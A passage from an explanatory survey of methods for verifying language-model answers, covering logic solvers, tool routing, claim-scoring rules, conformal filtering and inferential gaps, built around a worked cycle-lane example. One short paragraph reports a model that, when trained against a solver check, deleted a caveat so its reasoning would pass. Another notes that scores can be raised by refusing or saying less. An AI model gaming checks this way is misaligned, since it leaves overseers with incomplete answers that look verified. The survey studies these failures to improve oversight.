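| The cycle lanes have made cycling safer. | Causal conclusion | None that could settle it |

### A percentage and a rule

To check the claim that injuries fell by 25%, the model looks up the two counts and writes the expression (50 − 40) / 50 × 100. The calculator returns 20, so the model marks the claim as wrong. The calculator doesn't check whether 50 and 40 are the right counts or whether the model wrote the right expression. If the model divided by 40 instead of 50, the calculator would return 25 and the false claim would pass.

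Rules need a different tool. Suppose the reply contains this argument:

> Every town that cuts cyclist injuries by at least 15% in a year qualifies for a safety award. The town cut them by 20% in 2023. It therefore qualifies.

A model can translate this into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about individuals that uses terms like "every", "some", "not" and "if". This automatic translation is called autoformalization. Here ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if ... then":

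- Premise 1: ∀x (Cut(x) ≥ 15 → Award(x))
- Premise 2: Cut(town) = 20
- Conclusion: Award(town)

A solver is a program that looks for a way to make a set of formulas true together. If none exists, the set is unsatisfiable. To test the argument, the system gives the solver both premises and the negated conclusion, "the town does not qualify". Premise 1 implies that the town qualifies, because 20 is at least 15. This contradicts the negated conclusion, so the set is unsatisfiable. The premises therefore entail the conclusion, because they can't both be true while it is false.

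If the set were satisfiable, the conclusion wouldn't follow, but it could still be true. A second test, using the conclusion itself instead of its negation, separates the possible cases:

| Premises with the negated conclusion | Premises with the conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Entailed |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Contradicted |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Neither |
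| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The premises contradict each other |

If the town had cut injuries by only 10%, the verdict would be "neither", because the rule doesn't cover towns below 15%. The last row matters because contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so a system that ran only the first test would accept any claim drawn from them.

### From one tool per task to one per claim

FacTool, which Chern and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system with several tools. Depending on the type of task, it searched the web for general knowledge, used Google Scholar to check references, or ran Python for calculations and model-written code.

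*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) has a model choose the tools for checking a solution. The model first checks whether the solution is complete and consistent, then picks a Python interpreter, a logic solver, a search engine or some combination. It solves the question with these tools and compares the result with the original solution. With GPT-4o as both writer and verifier, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 75% with a plain prompt to 85% on competition mathematics, but only from 75% to 76% on the logic problems in the FOLIO dataset. VerifiAgent chooses tools for a whole solution, which works less well for a reply that mixes records, percentages and causal conclusions.

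In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model turns a solution into an ordered list of key claims. It judges the simple ones itself and sends the others to an algebra program, a solver or Python. When a claim fails, the system stops and rewrites the solution from that point. Accuracy averaged 63.8% across five mathematics datasets and four models, compared with 50.3% for the best of the other methods tested.

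The system also checks claims that the solution never states. In one example, the problem asks for all real roots of an equation, and the solution gives 2 and −1. Substitution confirms that both are roots, but a separate check on whether the solution found every answer to x² = 4 shows that −2 is missing.

Zou and colleagues prove that an answer is correct and complete if every claim passes, provided that the claims cover everything that matters and each check is reliable. These two assumptions are close to premises (3) and (5). Coverage is easier to achieve in mathematics, where "find all real roots" defines a complete answer, than for a question such as whether cycle lanes work, which doesn't define one.

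### How VeriCoT fills in missing premises

Most written reasoning leaves some premises unstated, so a solver would reject it even when readers would accept it. *VeriCoT* handles this by looking for the missing premises. It processes each step in order:

1. A model translates the step into logic, using terms from earlier steps where possible. If it needs a new term, such as "age", it adds one and tries again, up to three times.
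2. A solver checks whether the step contradicts the statements that VeriCoT has already accepted, or follows from them.
3. If neither is the case, a model suggests premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. VeriCoT keeps those that are consistent with the accepted statements.
4. The solver checks whether the step now follows.

In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. One step is that Charlie is at most 18. To derive this from his birth year, VeriCoT has to add the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Another step is that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. The solver also accepts this step, because the source document has a broader rule that covers children under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies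 then follows without further premises.

The paper also claims that VeriCoT would find a contradiction if the step had given Charlie's age as "at most 15". That's a mistake, because a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The step would only be unsupported.

A step that doesn't pass gets one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Example of a failed step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Certain pores in cell membranes let large drug molecules through. | The accepted statements limit the pores to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of mass) and imply that these drug molecules are heavier. |
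| Ungrounded | In a puzzle about animals, the mouse eats the tiger and no other animal eats anything. | VeriCoT found no premises to support the second part. |
| Untranslatable | A tax rule "might" have jurisdictional implications. | The translator couldn't express a mere possibility. |

Whether VeriCoT labels a step "contradicted" or "ungrounded" depends on which premises it has collected. The animal puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog, so the translated step is false. But VeriCoT hadn't added that fact to its premises, so the solver couldn't find the contradiction.

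### What a failed proof means

VeriCoT accepts a chain of reasoning only if every step passes. This rule can be too strict, because a failed proof often doesn't mean the reasoning is bad. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, found that a theorem prover rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied a single if-then rule, but between 21.5% and 28.7% of steps that paraphrased something or combined several inferences, which a reader might accept.

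Their own system therefore never counts a failed proof against the model. The model writes a proof in which each step cites its premises, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The prover tests each step, and the system sets aside any it can't prove. If the verdict was uncertain, the prover tries to settle the question using the original premises and the proved steps. If the verdict was true or false, it stands even when the prover can't confirm any of the steps. This works for improving answers, but it doesn't protect against a model that is confidently wrong.

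Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, take a middle position. LogicTrack checks each step as the model writes it, so a mistake can't spread to later steps before the system catches it. The model lists the premises, any background assumptions and the conclusion. A second model translates them, and a solver runs the test with the negated conclusion. The step's score is

λ × (premise score) + (1 − λ) × (proof score)

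where λ sets the weight of each part. The premise score is 1 if the premises are grounded, acceptable and consistent with each other, and 0 otherwise. The proof score is 1 for a proved step, 0 for a refuted or untranslatable one, and somewhere in between if the solver can't decide. If the step's score or the running average is too low, the model rewrites the step using feedback from the solver.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) labels each step as a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion, and runs calculations as code. It doesn't use formal proofs to check deductions. Instead, a model is given the premises and the named rule of inference, and judges whether the claim follows. This method can check steps that a solver can't handle, but for deductions it again relies on a model's judgement.

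*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies an even weaker check to each step. A model solves logic puzzles one atomic claim at a time, such as "Alice has a cat", and a program rejects any claim that contradicts those it has already accepted. The program also fills in what follows from the accepted claims. It doesn't check whether the clues entail a claim, so a made-up claim passes if nothing contradicts it yet.

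On 35 puzzles, a version of SymStep that also told the model which unknown to work on next solved 97%, while ordinary step-by-step prompting solved none. Most of the gain seems to come from that guidance. In a separate puzzle test, the model solved every puzzle with guidance alone and 72% with checking alone. On 15 law-school admission problems, SymStep and asking the model directly for the answer both got all 15 correct.

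It seems best for a supervisor to keep "not proved" as a separate verdict and send those steps to another verifier. Rejecting them discards good reasoning, but ignoring them leaves part of the answer unchecked.

### How much passes, and what it gains

The systems report different measures of how much they can check:

| System and material | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT, rule puzzles | Whole chains that passed | 45% |
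| VeriCoT, biomedical questions | Whole chains that passed | 25% |
| VeriCoT, tax law | Whole chains that passed | 15% |
| LogicTrack with GPT-4o-mini, tax law | Steps that passed before any rewriting | 67% |
| *Prove What You Can*, logic problems | Steps proved | 93% |
| VeryTrace, competition mathematics | Calculation checks done by code | 81% |
| VeryTrace, stories about family relationships | Calculation checks done by code | 3% |

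The VeriCoT, LogicTrack and *Prove What You Can* figures combine translation and proof, so the share of steps a model could translate is higher than the share that passed. VeriCoT's figures also look low because one failed step rejects the whole chain. If each step had an independent 85% chance of passing, a five-step chain would pass 44% of the time. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models probably translate better.

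Filling in missing premises made a large difference. Without it, VeriCoT passed 3.3% of the chains on rule puzzles and 0.6% on tax law.

Passing VeriCoT is some evidence that a chain's final answer is right. On rule puzzles, 94% of the chains that passed had correct answers, compared with 76% of all chains. On biomedical questions, the figures were 84% and 81%, but only about 86 chains passed, so the gap could be due to chance.

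Getting more steps to pass doesn't always produce more correct answers. With GPT-4o-mini on tax law, LogicTrack reduced the share of unverified steps from 33% to 11%, and accuracy rose from 60% to 73%. On LogiQA, a set of logical reading questions, unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but accuracy fell too, from 62% to 55%. The pass rate rises partly by design, because the model rewrites steps that fail.

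Canoğlu and Qara found another reason why valid steps don't guarantee a correct answer. On a dataset of long logic problems, the models' own verdicts were right only 65% of the time even when the prover had confirmed the whole proof. The models tended to write valid steps, stop too early and answer "uncertain". Letting the prover decide these cases raised average accuracy on that dataset from 65.0% to 78.8%, compared with 73.9% for the best existing method.

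Zhong and colleagues tested how much code adds by replacing VeryTrace's mechanical checks with model judgements. The system solved 27 of 30 competition mathematics problems with code and 25 without it. On planning tasks for a simulated robot, code made almost no difference in small worlds but raised the success rate from 77% to 82% in large ones. As a stand-alone verifier of school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones.

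The language model does most of the computation. SymStep's checking program takes less time than a model call, whereas VeriCoT may need several calls to translate a single step and find its premises. The number of checks in VeryTrace grows in proportion to the number of steps, and it allows up to five rounds of repair. A good verifier can save computation elsewhere. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o with VerifiAgent averaged 1.5 attempts per problem and reached 74.0% accuracy, slightly above the 73.5% it reached by majority vote over ten attempts.

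### Errors before the tool runs

A solver checks only the translation it receives, which may not match the original sentence. The *VeriCoT* paper acknowledges that a proof shows the translated reasoning follows from the collected premises but can't guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct. Errors can enter when the system chooses the tool, translates the claim or adds background assumptions.

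A routing error sends a claim to a tool that checks something else. If a system treats "the lanes have made cycling safer" as a calculation, it might check only that 40 is less than 50 and accept the claim, without testing whether the lanes caused the drop. Such errors are a risk because the models that Jacovi and colleagues tested often misidentified a step's type.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of translation error. Some translations don't run, so the system can at least detect the error. Others run but mean something different from the original, like the percentage calculation that divided by 40. Error messages from the solver help only with the first kind.

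A wrong translation can also make the premises contradict each other. Suppose a street with a cycle lane or a bus stop, but not both, needs no warning sign, while a street with both needs one. Hill Road has both. If the translation drops "but not both", the premises imply that Hill Road both needs a sign and doesn't need one. The solver can then prove anything, including that injuries doubled. Contradictory translations like this caused 41 of the 52 wrong corrections in Canoğlu and Qara's tests.

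Draft-and-Prune has a model write several plans for translating a problem into a program, then write a program for each plan. It discards any program that gives no answer or more than one, and takes a majority vote among the rest. On law-school admission problems, GPT-4 reached 78% accuracy this way, compared with 53% for the best existing method based on translation. But the filter relies on each question having exactly one right option. It can't detect a wrong translation that gives a single answer, and open-ended questions rarely have a fixed list of options.

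A writer trained to pass this check could also learn to leave out caveats. In VeriCoT's tax example, the step that couldn't be translated was a caveat that the rule might depend on jurisdiction. After receiving the error, the model deleted the step, and the revised reasoning passed. The caveat wasn't necessary for that question, but in a policy report it might be the most important sentence.

Background assumptions can make a weak argument valid. A system looking for a premise to support the conclusion about the cycle lanes could add "If injuries fall after a town opens cycle lanes, the lanes have made cycling safer." The conclusion then follows and passes the solver's check. VeriCoT can ask a model to judge each added premise, and on its three datasets the judge accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense ones. This is still one model assessing another's assumptions, but because the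 assumption is now written out, a person can see it and reject it.

An added assumption can also cause a false alarm. The contradiction about membrane pores depends on VeriCoT's added common-sense premise that all the drug molecules in question weigh more than 1,000 daltons. The solver showed that the statements, as translated, can't all be true, but not which one was wrong.

VeryTrace tries to keep the writer's assumptions from influencing the check by having one model extract the facts and constraints from the question before any model translates the reasoning. This appeared to help on mathematics and planning, but not on the family stories. However, the translator then adds any further assumptions that the reasoning states, and the audit checks only whether they are consistent with the question, so an unsupported assumption could pass.

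### Which parts of an open-ended answer tools can reach

Tools work best when the answer supplies numbers or explicit rules. They can check percentages, unit conversions, dates, totals from a table, and whether a case meets stated conditions. They can also find inconsistent numbers, such as a total that differs from the sum of its parts.

Code can also help with some uncertain conclusions. Suppose the risk to cyclists was the same in 2022 and 2023, and each of the 90 injuries was equally likely to happen in either year. A short program would show that 40 or fewer injuries would fall in 2023 about 17% of the time. The fall to 40 is therefore weak evidence that anything changed. But the calculation assumes that the injuries were independent and that people cycled equally often in both years. The second assumption is false, since the number of trips fell.

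Tools help much less with judging whether a rule is good, whether an analogy fits, or how much weight a study deserves. A model could write formulas for any of these judgements, but the formulas would contain the disputed assumptions. Canoğlu and Qara also point out that their method covers only first-order logic, and that reasoning about time, possibility, or conclusions that new evidence can overturn would need other translators and solvers. Policy arguments and forecasts involve all three kinds of reasoning.

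## From verdicts on claims to a verdict on the answer

Premise (4) is that the verdicts on claims can be combined into a verdict on the whole answer. The usual rules score an answer by the share of claims that pass, by whether all pass, or by whether enough pass. An answer can do well under one rule and badly under another.

### Three rules for combining verdicts

Suppose a splitter separates the length of the cycle lanes from their opening date. The cycle-lane reply then has seven claims. Five are supported, but the 25% drop and the conclusion about safety fail.

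The simplest rule is the average, or factual precision:

P = S / N

where S is the number of supported claims and N is the number of claims. The reply scores 5/7, or 71%. FActScore uses this rule and averages P over all the questions that a model answers. Min and colleagues preferred it to an all-or-nothing rule, which would give zero both to an answer with two-thirds of its claims supported and to one with a tenth.

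The average gives every claim equal weight, although a scorer could weight claims by importance. It also rewards saying less. A model can raise its FActScore by refusing hard questions, because the score excludes refusals. ChatGPT refused to write 14% of the biographies, and counting those refusals as zeros would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%.

The conjunction rule accepts an answer only if every claim passes. It suits a proof or a set of dosage instructions, where one mistake can ruin the result. It can be too strict for other answers, since it would reject the cycle-lane reply for a wrong date for the mayor's re-election, just as it would for a wrong injury count.

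The third rule, F1@K, came with SAFE and adds a target of K supported claims. As Song and colleagues define it for VeriScore, recall is

R = min(S / K, 1)

and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is zero if no claim is supported. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so an answer needs to be both accurate and detailed to score well. The table shows scores for four versions of the reply, with K set to 5 and to 10.

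| Version of the reply | Supported | Average | Conjunction | F1@5 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 7 | 71% | Fail | 83% | 59% |
| Percentage corrected | 6 of 7 | 86% | Fail | 92% | 71% |
| Percentage corrected, conclusion not extracted | 6 of 6 | 100% | Pass | 100% | 75% |
| Only the opening date | 1 of 1 | 100% | Pass | 33% | 18% |

The third version is the most worrying. An extractor might skip "The lanes have made cycling safer" because it classifies the sentence as an interpretation. The average and the conjunction then both give the reply a perfect score, but a reader still sees the unsupported conclusion and doesn't learn that cycle trips fell by 30%. F1@10 gives the reply 75% only because it is short, and four more true facts about the mayor would raise that to 100%.

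This is because F1@K departs from the usual definition of recall, the share of the facts an answer ought to contain that it does contain. Nobody has a list of those facts, so K stands in for the list's length. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a subject area. Adding a few models that write long answers could therefore lower every other model's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is an easier target because at least half of the answers will reach it.

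*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and objects that it doesn't reflect how many claims an answer should contain. The paper reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. That seems better for a supervisor, who can then see whether an answer scored badly because it was wrong or because it was brief. The paper also objects that recall can exceed 1, but Song and colleagues' formula caps recall at 1.

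### Why confidence in each claim is not confidence in all of them

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't change the probability that the others are, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The report therefore probably contains an error, even though each claim is very likely to be true.

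| Chance that each claim is true | 10 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

For a 95% chance that all 40 claims are true, each would need a 99.87% chance of being true. The verifier's mistakes also compound. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good claims, independently of each other, the conjunction rule will reject 55% of flawless 40-claim reports.

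Philosophers know a version of this problem as the preface paradox, which Makinson (1965) introduced without using probabilities in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and says in the preface, that at least one statement in this book is false. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

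Makinson tentatively resolves the paradox by distinguishing the rationality of each belief from the rationality of the whole set. The example shows that each belief is rational, and the paradox arises only if one concludes that the set is rational too. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set. A supervisor can avoid this by keeping the probabilities, since it's consistent to give each claim a 98% chance of being true and the whole report a 45% chance of being free of errors.

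The 45% figure assumes that errors are independent, but errors in real answers are often related. An answer that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the awards wrong together. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate, and suggested that this was partly because earlier errors spread through the text. The next table keeps every claim at 98% and changes only how the errors are related.

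| How errors occur among the 40 claims | Chance of no errors | Average number of errors if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same report | 20% | 1 |
| Independently | 45% | 1.4 |
| In groups of five that are all right or all wrong | 85% | 5.4 |
| All 40 right or all 40 wrong | 98% | 40 |

In all four rows the expected score under the average rule is 98%. When errors cluster, a flawless report is more likely, but a flawed one is much worse. A supervisor who knows only how reliable each claim is can't tell these cases apart.

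### Filtering out doubtful claims

Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole answer, a system can delete the claims it doubts and return the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide how much to delete. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method aims to leave no false claims in at least a share 1 − α of answers. It works as follows:

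1. Collect n calibration answers, which are answers to questions like those the system will face. Split them into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and have people label each claim as true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that would remove all its false claims.
3. Sort these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
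4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff.

With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th lowest cutoff is 0.82. The lowest cutoff that would remove all of a new answer's false claims is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, that cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than 0.82, so filtering at 0.82 has a 90% chance of removing all the new answer's false claims.

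Now suppose the claims in the cycle-lane reply get these confidence scores:

| Claim | Confidence | Cutoff of 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| The lanes are 12 km long. | 0.95 | Kept |
| The lanes opened in January 2023. | 0.90 | Kept |
| The town had 50 injuries in 2022. | 0.85 | Kept |
| The town had 40 injuries in 2023. | 0.80 | Deleted |
| The mayor was re-elected in 2021. | 0.75 | Deleted |
| Injuries fell by 25%. | 0.60 | Deleted |
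| The lanes have made cycling safer. | 0.40 | Deleted |

A cutoff just above 0.60 would have been enough to remove both bad claims. The calibrated cutoff also removes two good ones, leaving no claim about whether injuries changed.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter must then delete more claims. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best scores by having GPT-4 write five other answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim. They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. On competition mathematics, deleting about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

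They also describe a compromise between the average and the conjunction, which requires only a chosen fraction of the remaining claims to be true. This gained little in their tests.

The guarantee mainly assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. Calibrating on biographies and then filtering policy reports would violate this assumption, as would switching to a new model or training the old one against the filter. The 90% is also an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so a filter could be right 99% of the time on famous people and 60% on obscure ones and still meet its target.

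Another weakness is that an empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested filtering on systems that search several times before they answer. They used two small models and 60 questions from each of three datasets. With a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. The results for GPT-4o-mini show how it reached that target:

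| Dataset | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Kept claims that were supported | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 96.9% | 95.1% |

On Natural Questions, the filter removed every claim from nine in ten answers, and more than a quarter of the remaining answers still contained an unsupported claim. The confidence score is probably part of the problem. A claim scored high if it was similar to a retrieved document that was similar to the question, but a false claim can easily resemble a document on the same topic. The same small models also wrote the answers and labelled the claims. Better scores would let a filter keep more claims, but users would still need to know how many answers it leaves empty.

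### Keeping a claim only with its premises

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. In an example from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025), a solution calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two results equal. The original filter deletes the second calculation but keeps the step that uses it. Every remaining claim is true, but a reader can't see where that step came from.

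They therefore use a stricter standard called coherent factuality, which requires each claim to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. A model first draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter then tries a series of cutoffs, and at each one it deletes the doubtful claims and everything that depends on them. In the town's premise graph, deleting "Injuries fell by 25%" would also delete "The town met its target". Calibration works as before, except that each answer's cutoff is now the one at which the remaining argument first becomes incoherent.

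On competition mathematics, this method made 90% of the filtered solutions coherent while keeping close to 80% of the claims. With a target of 85% coherent solutions, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. The original filter missed its targets under the stricter standard.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The model's original error rate was 28%. With the filter set to a 5% error rate, the model's error rate fell to 10% when it started from coherent solutions, but only to 26% when it started from solutions filtered claim by claim. With the filter set to 10%, the two results were closer, at about 11% and 17%.

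An argument without errors can still fail to answer the question. With the filter set to a 10% error rate, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. The definition also doesn't require relevance, so a coherent digression would pass.

The method also assumes that a claim stays deducible when someone adds more true information. This holds in mathematics but not for conclusions like the one about cycling safety. Even where it holds, the graph can be hard to draw. GPT-4o had difficulty with long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical because most facts about a person don't follow from one another.

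### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

All these rules need a list of claims, but a judge could also read the whole answer and give one verdict. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two approaches on questions that did have a reference answer. A model saw the question, the reference and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang tested four sets of instructions:

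- **Whole answer:** judge the candidate against a list of criteria, without splitting it.
- **Split answer:** list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference.
- **Split reference:** list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Split both:** do both of these checks.

The three datasets test different failures. The flawed candidates give half the answers to an ambiguous question in ASQA, give half of a list in QAMPARI, and state a misconception in TruthfulQA. The table shows accuracy over 400 candidates per dataset.

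| Dataset and judge | Whole answer | Split answer | Split reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 92.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |

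Splitting the answer was the worst option on both datasets where completeness mattered. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it split the reference. A list of the answer's claims doesn't show what is missing, so a judge can confirm every claim and still accept an incomplete answer as supported. On ASQA and QAMPARI, splitting the answer also used more tokens than judging it whole. On TruthfulQA, where the task is to spot a false statement, splitting the answer did at least as well as judging it whole, though the difference was clear for only two of the four judges.

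The whole-answer instructions mentioned completeness and the split-answer instructions did not, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. On a smaller set of ASQA answers, the gap remained when the split-answer instructions also asked for completeness.

The size of the advantage from splitting the reference is less certain. Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the list of correct answers in half, and that method checks for almost exactly this kind of omission. The supported answers were word-for-word copies of the reference. When Zhang relabelled 60 candidates by hand, nine of the incomplete ASQA answers seemed acceptable because everything in them was correct. By those labels, splitting the answer came first for all three judges tested and splitting the reference came last, although the gaps were only a few answers. The best method therefore depends on whether "supported"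 means free of errors or complete.

The method that was best at detecting omissions can't be used on an open-ended question, because there is no reference answer to split. Someone could write a list of what a good answer should cover, but the judge could detect that the reply left out cycle trips only if the list included them.

### What a combined verdict can support

Premise (4) holds for a limited verdict. With reliable verdicts on claims, a supervisor can say what share of an answer is supported, which is useful for comparing models. With suitable calibration data, they can also say how often filtered answers will contain no false claims, which is useful for deciding which statements to pass on to a reader.

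Neither establishes that an answer's conclusion is right, because that depends on which claims support the conclusion. Every rule here except coherent filtering treats the answer as an unordered list of claims. For the cycle-lane reply, "five of seven claims passed" is less useful than knowing that the two failures were the percentage and the main conclusion. A supervisor who has to accept or reject a single answer should keep the separate verdicts alongside any overall score.

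## Leaps of inference between supported claims

The cycle-lane reply passes every factual check once its percentage is corrected, but it still doesn't show that the lanes made cycling safer. An inferential leap is a move from stated claims to a conclusion that they don't establish or that needs an unstated premise. A verifier that checks claims one at a time can miss the leap because it lies in the step between them. This is a problem for premise (5), that the claims contain everything that matters.

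### Three kinds of gap

Almost all writing leaves something out, so a gap isn't necessarily a fault. Each of these invented steps relies on something the writer hasn't stated:

| Step | What the writer left out | Is it a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The lanes opened in January 2023, so cyclists could use them that summer. | The lanes stayed open. | No, if the town's records agree |
| The town recorded 40 injuries to cyclists in 2023, so 40 cyclists got hurt. | The records are complete, and nobody got hurt twice. | Yes, because this is probably false |
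| Injuries fell after the lanes opened, so the lanes have made cycling safer. | Nothing else explains the fall. | It depends on how strong the evidence is |

The step about the summer needs one more fact, which a verifier can look up. Adding the missing premise would make the step about 40 cyclists valid, but that premise is probably false, since some cyclists never report minor injuries.

The step about safety infers a cause from a change over time. Its writer probably didn't mean it as a proof. Evidence can support such a conclusion strongly or weakly without entailing it, as it can when someone generalises from a sample or chooses the best explanation of some facts. A verifier that demanded strict validity would therefore reject most conclusions in science and policy.

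### Warrants and Carroll's regress

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the rule or assumption that justifies a step from evidence to conclusion. The table shows his best-known example, about a man called Harry, beside the cycle-lane reply, with the missing parts filled in.

| Part of the argument | Toulmin's example | Cycle-lane reply |
|---|---|---|
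| Grounds | Harry was born in Bermuda. | Injuries fell after the lanes opened. |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. | When injuries fall after a town opens lanes, the lanes are usually the reason. |
| Backing for the warrant | Nationality law | Studies of other towns |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were foreigners | Unless something else changed too |
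| Conclusion | Harry is a British subject. | The lanes have made cycling safer. |

The reply states the grounds and the conclusion but not the warrant that connects them, so a splitter can't extract the warrant, even though it is the most doubtful part of the argument.

Requiring writers to state every warrant might seem to solve this. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why the process would never end. Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument from geometry:

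- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each new premise creates another step from the premises to Z, and that step needs another premise.

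The usual lesson is that a reasoner has to apply rules of inference, not just write them down as premises. Any verifier must therefore be able to judge some steps without more premises. A logic solver does this with rules built into its program, and a language model does it with what it learned in training.

It's still useful to state some warrants. The one about cycle lanes is a claim about the world, so someone could look for evidence against it. But anyone who wants to know whether Carroll's C is true has to judge the original step. A writer can reasonably stop adding premises once only rules of logic remain unstated.

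### When a failed check is harmless

A step may fail to follow from its cited premises only because the citation is incomplete. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, audited human-written solutions to the logic problems in the P-FOLIO dataset. The writers had listed the premises for each step. A language model translated each step into formal logic, and a solver tested whether the cited premises entailed it. Of the 1,305 steps tested, 230 failed. Ansari and Liza then retested those 230 using all the premises in the problem, and manually examined the steps that still failed.

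| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Followed from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Followed only from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Human reasoning error | 21 |
| Translation error | 11 |
| Error in the dataset's annotations | 7 |

One of the 191 steps concluded that a German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. Its writer cited the premise about his memberships but not the one stating that he was a German politician. In one of the 21 reasoning errors, the premise was that a Harry Styles song was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century, and the writer concluded that it was neither.

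Only 9% of the failures were therefore confirmed reasoning errors. The true share could be higher, because a conclusion that follows from the problem passes the second test even if the writer reached it by invalid reasoning. The sample was also selective. Ansari and Liza kept only 386 of the 871 problems they started with, mainly because the dataset's formulas for many of the others were unusable or didn't support the official answer.

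Rejecting any solution with a failed step would have been far too strict, because only 52% of the human-written solutions met all of the audit's criteria. Testing failed steps again with more premises is a sensible remedy for logic problems, which provide every premise, but open-ended answers don't. The conclusion about cycling safety, for example, wouldn't follow even if a verifier tested it against everything else in the reply.

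Another remedy is to write out the missing steps. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines a "thought leap" as necessary reasoning left out between neighbouring steps. The researchers deleted up to three steps from complete mathematics solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find and fill the gaps. They then used this model to expand existing training data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 49.7% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the expanded data, compared with 43.9% after training on the original.

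Finding the right gaps seems to matter. With a smaller model from the Qwen family, the expanded data raised average accuracy by 3.4 points when the gap-finder chose where to add steps, and by 0.6 points when the researchers chose places at random. This evidence is indirect because the accuracy gains measure how useful the expanded solutions are for training.

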